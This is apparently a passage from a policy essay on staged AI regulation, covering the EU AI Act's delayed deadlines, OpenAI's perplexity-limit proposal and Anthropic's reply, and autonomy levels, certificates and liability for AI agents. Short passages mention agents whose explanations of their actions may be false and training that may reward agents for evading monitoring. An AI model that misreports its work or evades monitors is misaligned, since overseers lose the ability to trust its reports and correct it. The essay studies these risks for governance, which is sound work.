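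Neither law specifies which abilities are too dangerous. SB 53 requires large developers to set and explain their own capability thresholds. They can rewrite their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, so a rewrite like Anthropic's would be lawful. GovAI credits the companies' frameworks with serving as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules, which supports the idea that an early, voluntary stage can prepare legislators. But California also let companies change their own thresholds, which had proved to be the weakest feature of the voluntary frameworks.

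Developers that sign the code of practice accompanying the AI Act must define at least one level of risk that their model hasn't yet reached, so they can't leave the next stage undefined.

### Postponement by date

The AI Act also takes effect in steps, but this is mostly not staged regulation. It became law on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply from different dates. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates.

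| Rules | Original date | Date agreed in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| Duties for new general-purpose models, including those above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| The Commission's power to fine developers of these models | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
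| General-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | No change |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A program that screens job applicants counts as high-risk because of its use. The rules start applying to simple and advanced screening programs on the same day, so the delay doesn't let officials practise on the simpler ones first. By contrast, the extra duties tied to the 10^25 training-compute threshold begin whenever a developer trains a model that reaches it.

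Nobody can dispute whether a set date has arrived, which is one advantage of delaying rules by date instead of by capability threshold. But the date is fixed regardless of how the technology develops. Companies can use the extra sixteen months before the hiring rules apply to sell much more capable systems than legislators had in mind. The year between the duties for general-purpose models and the power to fine their developers had the same weakness, because companies released several generations of models in that time.

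### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed that AI companies agree on shared limits, which would address Anthropic's complaint about pausing alone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

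*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because California's permits also let a company advance as far as it can justify, and the state still stopped Cruise, although California had an agency that could refuse permission.

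For a yardstick they suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case for it a week earlier as OpenAI's chief scientist. Testers give the model text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the loss, or log-perplexity, is

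−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

and the perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

OpenAI put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability of the right token rose only from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with the model that produced the mathematics.

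### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, however, Kaplan (2026) considers loss a good research tool but a poor basis, on its own, for a limit.

One problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and not reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for success. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

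OpenAI's own figures support this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of the progress between the two models, including models that reason at length.

Kaplan also argues that companies could easily make the figure look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

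A less obvious trick would be to train a model to put half of its probability on a symbol that never occurs in real text, and then delete the symbol before release. Until then, every correct token would get half the probability it otherwise would, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.76 would score 1.45, far worse than GPT-3.5, but would work as well as before once the symbol was deleted.

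An auditor who could read the code would catch either trick. Legitimate differences between companies' models are harder to deal with. Companies split text into tokens in different ways, and a model that splits a passage into 80 tokens will have a loss per token 25% higher than an equally good one that splits it into 100. Scoring per character would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set. They are less sure what counts as gaming if a company changes its training goal for good reasons and its perplexity gets worse.

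Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely than pretraining to make models pursue things their makers didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants more attention to AI's share of the development work and to monitoring. These measures are more directly related to the danger but harder to interpret. METR had just spent weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up AI research, and was still quite uncertain afterward.

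### Perplexity and the speed cap

Like the UN's original 60 km/h cap, a perplexity limit is a single number that regulators could raise in steps. The cap was based on stopping distance, since a car at 60 km/h could stop within the range its sensors had to cover, whereas no formula predicts what a model will be able to do at a loss of 0.70.

| Limit | When the figure is known | Link to harm | Easiest way round it |
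|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cap | At any moment | Braking distance grows with the square of speed | Tamper with the car |
| Training computation | Before training | Loose, and weaker as methods improve | Train more efficiently |
| Perplexity | After pretraining | Real, but nobody can predict it in detail | Spoil the score, or rely on reinforcement learning |
| Biology threshold | After weeks or months of tests | Direct | Test the model badly |

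Perplexity does improve on computation by reflecting better methods as well as bigger training runs, and much of the recent progress has come from methods. Larsen and colleagues think other ways of slowing AI down would be better, but they still support a perplexity limit because it would delay more capable models and give companies a first standard to amend and extend. They also expect somebody would notice flagrant cheating.

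Their main worry is a sudden jump in effective computing power when the limit rises. Unless the agreement also restricts research into better training methods, companies will keep finding them while the limit holds. If those methods make each unit of computation three times as effective every year, a company that waited a year could start its next run with three times the effective computing power on the day the limit was lifted. The UN's change to 130 km/h had no such effect, because a higher legal limit did not improve the cars already on German roads.

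## Proposals to regulate AI agents by their level of autonomy

Several researchers would regulate AI agents by how much they do without asking, and most of them borrow from the SAE levels for cars. A perplexity limit, by contrast, would apply equally to a model that answers questions in a chat window and to one that spends its user's money overnight. To compare the researchers' scales, suppose a woman gives an agent access to her email, a payment card and a web browser, and tells it to get her to a conference in Lyon and replace her broken suitcase.

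### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name each level after the user's role. The table applies their levels to the trip.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She plans the trip and opens the booking sites. The agent suggests searches and summarises emails when she asks. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide the work. She can edit what the agent does or take over at any time. |
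| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for her preferences, such as how early she is willing to leave. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the train, hotel and suitcase. It asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to pay. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent books and pays. She can read its log or switch it off. |

The same model with the same tools could work at any of these levels. Feng and colleagues therefore treat autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. A developer can make a strong model ask before every purchase, or let a weak one run unattended on simple tasks. They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background has a lot of autonomy but little agency.

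If they are right, a regulator could cap the autonomy of agents without first settling how capable they are, which has proved hard with capability thresholds. But the level alone is a poor guide to danger, as it was for the slow driverless shuttle. A Level 5 agent that reorders printer paper for up to €20 a week can do little damage, while a Level 4 agent with access to a company's bank account can do a great deal if the person who approves its payments no longer checks them. Feng and colleagues partly accept this, pointing out that a Level 4 agent may be about as risky as a Level 5 agent that gets past an obstacle alone if a user can get the Level 4 agent past it with one click.

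### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may work. It might be a government agency, a nonprofit such as METR or a company. Certification would take these steps:

1. The developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is like a safety case but argues that the agent stays at or below a stated level.
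2. The certifying body runs its own private tests.
3. If the agent passes, the body issues a certificate that covers one combination of model, prompts, tools and working environment.
4. If the developer changes any of these, it has to renew the certificate, though a minor change might need only a quick review.

London and Danks wanted a new evaluation of a vehicle after the same kinds of change. This could be a heavy burden for agents, because developers alter them often. If a developer connected the travel agent to a new booking site every week, the agent's certificate would need 52 renewals a year. The certificate would also cover less than buyers might assume, since it would show that the agent asks before it pays but not that it tends to choose the right hotel.

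Other researchers have adopted the levels quickly. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, uses them unchanged, and *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts them for regulated work. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines its own five levels by how much autonomy an organisation is willing to allow. These schemes help organisations govern their own agents, but they don't give an outside authority the power to check.

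### Who pays for the wrong ticket

In *Levels of Autonomy*, Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2024) proposed a scale with a different purpose, to help courts decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. They developed it further in a policy brief published by Interface. Its five levels run from narrow tasks under close oversight to open-ended goals with very little oversight. The scale is based on the range of the agent's functions and the outside tools it can access, as well as the user's control.

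They take their principle from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which moves responsibility from driver to company once the car drives itself. Suppose the travel agent buys a €400 non-refundable ticket for the wrong week. If the user saw the date and approved the purchase, she would normally bear the loss. If the agent bought the ticket without asking, the developer would bear more of it. The brief is inconsistent about Level 3, in the middle of the scale. In its summary, responsibility starts to shift at that level, but in its main text the user is still responsible.

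Soder and colleagues think strict liability might be appropriate at Level 5. They would still leave some responsibility with users at every level, because users with nothing at risk might deploy a highly autonomous agent carelessly. They also suggest insurance on the British model.

They hope developers would respond by building in approval steps, because an agent that asks first would expose them to less liability. But a developer could get the same protection from approval steps that don't work. It could send users forty requests a day until they click "yes" out of habit, then blame them for the wrong ticket. Uber similarly relied on the employees in its cars when it argued that it needed no permit. To keep developers from doing this, a court would have to ask whether the request gave the user a fair chance to notice the mistake, for example by displaying the date clearly.

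The brief acknowledges that cars are an imperfect model. They put lives at risk directly, but driving is a fairly bounded task. Nobody yet knows how well the British liability rules work. AI agents also have no equivalent of Britain's authorisation scheme, so users have to judge for themselves whether an agent is safe enough.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) doubts that agents need a new system of liability. Courts already handle uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, where nobody may know whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Herbosch would refine existing doctrines of this kind. A court could refine them and still use an autonomy scale to judge how much care to expect from each party.

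### The case against full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued in 2025 that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run new code without human limits. In their view, the risks to people grow as people give agents more control, and safety risks are the most serious.

Others would allow exceptions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, agree that full autonomy is undesirable unless developers have contained the system's effects, limited its abilities and reliably aligned it with human aims. Feng and colleagues can imagine a Level 5 agent in a closed simulation, or in work so complex that human intervention would worsen the result.

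The effect of a ban would depend heavily on how it defined autonomy. A ban on Feng's Level 5 would prohibit the printer-paper agent, but a company could exempt a far more dangerous system by adding an approval button. Mitchell's definition reflects the danger better because it covers what the agent can do as well as whether it asks for approval. But a ban based on it may already be hard to enforce, since many developers let agents write and run code.

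### Measuring an agent's autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy by how much human help it needs. Testers first run the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as Level 5. If not, they repeat the tasks with a person who gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate.

This test could mislead a regulator because it partly measures competence, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate from autonomy. For example, the developer might build the travel agent to book without ever asking. If the agent gets 60% of trips right and the pass mark is 80%, it fails the first round and the testers look for a lower level, even though it would never stop to ask in service. A bad agent could therefore appear less autonomous, and so safer, than a good one with the same design.

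In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) assessed agents by reading their code without running them, which made the method cheap and safe. Three researchers graded ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework for agents, as lower, middle or higher on each of five attributes: the actions the application can take, the environment it runs in, how freely its parts interact, how often it consults a person, and how well people can observe it.

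Eight of the ten applications could run arbitrary code, and seven never consulted the user in their main work. The researchers agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored 0.65 on how often the agent consults a person, but only 0.30 on the actions it can take, which matter most for the harm it could do. The low score is partly because developers add their own tools and other software.

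Code can also give a false impression of oversight. AutoGen has one setting for human input, with the options "always", "terminate" and "never". An agent set to "always" asks for input after every step, but if the developer has also given it an automatic reply, it may carry on when nobody answers. In some applications, one component consults the user while the others work without supervision. Inspecting the code would still help an inspector spot agents that never ask, provided the developer hands it over.

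### Grading several properties at once

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think a single level leaves out too much. They grade agents from 0 to 5 on four properties and illustrate this with real systems, including a Waymo car and Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet equipped with tools such as a browser.

| Property | Waymo car | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | What it helps a regulator decide |
|---|---|---|---|
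| Autonomy: acting without outside direction | 4 | 3 | How closely to monitor the agent |
| Efficacy: power to change its surroundings | 4 | 3 | How strong the safeguards should be |
| Goal complexity: handling aims with many parts | 4 | 4 | How hard it will be to check the agent's work |
| Generality: range of different tasks | 2 | 3 | Whether one industry's rules are enough |

An automated car is more autonomous and more powerful than an AI travel agent, but it has a narrower job. This is one reason to be careful about applying evidence from automated vehicles to AI agents. A transport regulator can specialise in driving, whereas an AI travel agent falls partly under consumer, data protection and payment rules.

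The efficacy scale fits the travel agent poorly. It gives the highest scores to systems that move physical things and lower scores to systems that affect the world through people. An agent that pays a hotel does neither, yet the payment takes effect at once and may be impossible to recover. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say their scale needs refining. They also warn that the grades can change when a developer adds a tool or gives the same agent to millions of people.

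Four scales with six grades each allow 1,296 profiles, so no law could set separate duties for all of them. A legislator could set duties for only a few combinations, for example by imposing strict duties on any agent that can both spend money and act without approval. That would be simpler than using the full profile, and it would still treat the printer-paper agent differently if the law included a minimum spending amount.

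### An operational design domain for software

The operational design domain (ODD) may be the most promising idea to borrow from automated vehicles. A regulator could let an agent act alone within stated limits and require approval for actions outside them.

| Limit on a car | Equivalent for the travel agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Types of road | Tools and websites | Three booking sites and one luggage shop |
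| Area | Accounts and data | Emails about travel only, and a prepaid card instead of the bank account |
| Speed | Amount and pace of spending | €300 per purchase and €600 per week |
| Weather | Conditions in which it must stop | The price has risen by more than 10% since the search |
| Safe stop | Reversible actions | Hold a refundable room and leave emails as drafts |

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* notes that existing law already restricts which data and systems an agent may reach and separately reserves certain decisions for people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agent's level of autonomy by the rights it uses without a human involved at that moment, such as the right to act or to delegate. The organisation would choose the level for each class of task. The travel agent might buy a train ticket without asking but need approval to book a non-refundable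 hotel.

Limits like these would make a first stage much safer, but they fail in ways that a car's limits don't.

Waymo took years to build a fleet of almost 4,000 cars, but a developer can send a new agent to a million users in a day because software can be copied instantly. If a faulty update made a million copies each waste €300, the loss would be €300 million, even though no agent had exceeded its spending limit. A regulator could cap the number of users, as it might cap the size of a fleet, if the company runs the agent on its own computers, but it would have no practical way to cap the number of users of software that anyone can download.

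The agent's tasks are also open-ended. "Get me to Lyon" might involve accepting a contract, arguing with an airline or sending a copy of a passport. Some permissions give an agent much more access than they appear to. Many websites let people reset a password by email, so an agent that can read the whole mailbox and use a browser may be able to get into accounts its user never mentioned. Permission to drive on a motorway does not extend to other places in this way.

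The third failure is that one setting can change an agent's level of autonomy. A developer who switches AutoGen's human input from "always" to "never" turns an agent that consults its user at every step into one that never does. The model and tools stay the same, so a certificate based on them alone would not reveal the change. A certifying body could require the developer to lock the setting, but users of free software could unlock it.

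### What governments have done

By late 2026 governments had mostly applied existing laws to agents and published guidance. *Mind The Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven public and academic frameworks in March and found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in major treaties or statutes. Researchers haven't agreed on a definition either, according to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026).

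The EU AI Act mentions "varying levels of autonomy" but does not attach duties to them. Under its rules for general-purpose models, the developer of the model behind the travel agent would have obligations, but few would probably apply to the agent itself. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents. The American standards agency, NIST, covers agents in its risk framework without defining them separately. Singapore, New Zealand and the Australian state of New South Wales have issued guidance.

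Osmond and Jego object to treating autonomy as a scale. They argue that a system becomes an agent when a developer puts a model in a loop, where it acts, looks at the result and acts again, and that this is a change of structure, not degree. They also warn that if regulators defined agents as Level 4 or 5 systems, Level 3 agents with the same loop and tools would escape the rules. This warning is sound, and Level 2 cars pose a similar problem. But their objection to a scale goes too far, because agents with the same loop can still differ in how often they consult their users. Their argument that rules should address the permissions and code that developers control is stronger.

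In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, warned in January 2026 about agents with overly broad purposes or more personal data than they need. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) looked at the AI Act and the regulation of online platforms, personal data and British financial services. They found in July that every regulator they reviewed was still researching or consulting on guidance for autonomous AI.

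Financial regulation had advanced the most. The Mills Review, carried out for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, recommended that the authority develop its own AI agents to supervise firms. A parliamentary committee asked for AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026. The Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system, and Reed and colleagues expected it to designate major AI providers by the end of the year.

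Existing data protection law tends to leave responsibility with the organisation that uses an automated system, whereas Soder and colleagues would shift some of it to the developer. For example, when the Dutch tax authority's automated system wrongly marked thousands of people from minorities as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The country's data protection regulator rejected this argument.

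### Why checking afterwards may be too late

Reed and colleagues argue that regulators can no longer rely mainly on reviewing failures after they happen. Regulators ordinarily assume that a firm can foresee the risks of its work, control them and explain its failures. But an AI agent chooses its own methods and may recruit other agents, and its explanation of its actions may be false. It may also respond differently to the same request next time, so a regulator can learn little from one breach about the next.

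A firm that uses an AI agent doesn't know everything its suppliers know. A bank, for example, doesn't know the weaknesses of the model its agent runs on. The model's developer knows them, but not how the bank will use the model. Firms also have a reason to avoid thorough monitoring, because it creates evidence that a regulator can use against them.

Reed and colleagues would keep most existing legal tools but extend the rules to suppliers and require agents to perform at least as well as a human would. Supervisors would monitor logs while the agents work, using other AI systems to do most of the reading, and might have the power to suspend an agent.

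Their argument is strongest on speed. If the travel agent starts buying tickets for the wrong week, a quarterly review comes far too late. The argument is weaker on what regulators can learn from failures. Even if nobody can predict which booking will go wrong, an agent that makes a mistake in one booking out of 500 will make about 100 mistakes in 50,000 bookings. An investigator could sort these by website, language or type of ticket and find a pattern without knowing why the model made each one.

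The proposed remedy also has problems. Supervisory agents built on the same few models might miss the same faults, and Reed and colleagues say that training may reward agents for getting around monitoring. They also suggest that the major AI providers might have to analyse the risks themselves, since regulators may lack the expertise. Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded their research.

### What a regulator could learn from approvals

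A regulator introducing these rules in stages might begin with agents that ask before each important step. It could learn more from this stage than the UN forum learned from Level 3 cars, because every request for approval records what the agent would have done alone. If an agent proposes a ticket for the wrong week and the user rejects it, the log records the mistake even though nobody lost money.

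But the log shows only the mistakes that users catch. Suppose one in 200 proposed purchases is wrong and users check only one request in ten. Of 100,000 proposals, 500 are wrong and users catch 50, so the agent appears ten times as accurate as it is. Auditors could correct for this by checking 2,000 approved purchases at random, in which they should find about nine mistakes. Users may also misjudge when they need to take over from an agent, as some participants did in a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues that Lassiter and Bent describe.

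Approvals also hide how mistakes build up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will make at least one mistake in about 18% of twenty-step trips. A careful user corrects the first mistake before the next step depends on it, so the log has no record of where the agent would have ended up. The log also contains little evidence of how the agent copes alone when a payment fails halfway or an airline cancels the train connection it sold. California's years of supervised driving left the same gap in the evidence, but it is easier to fill for software, because testers can give an agent a dummy mailbox and a fake card, create problems deliberately and watch what it does.

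Timing is the harder problem. Osmond and Jego describe agents that browse, send emails and deal with other services without asking for confirmation at each step, and companies already sell such agents to businesses and consumers. They are on the market alongside agents that do ask for confirmation, and sometimes the two are the same product with a different setting. A regulator therefore can't complete the first stage before the second begins, as it could with a car that needs type approval.

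A regulator could still grant permissions in stages. An agent might start with a €50 limit and only refundable purchases, and its developer could apply for broader permissions after giving the regulator its approval logs and the results of an independent audit. The AI Act requires organisations to keep logs when they use high-risk systems, but a shopping agent would not normally count as one. A regulator that wants approval logs would therefore have to require them specifically, and soon, because users who switch off approvals stop producing them.
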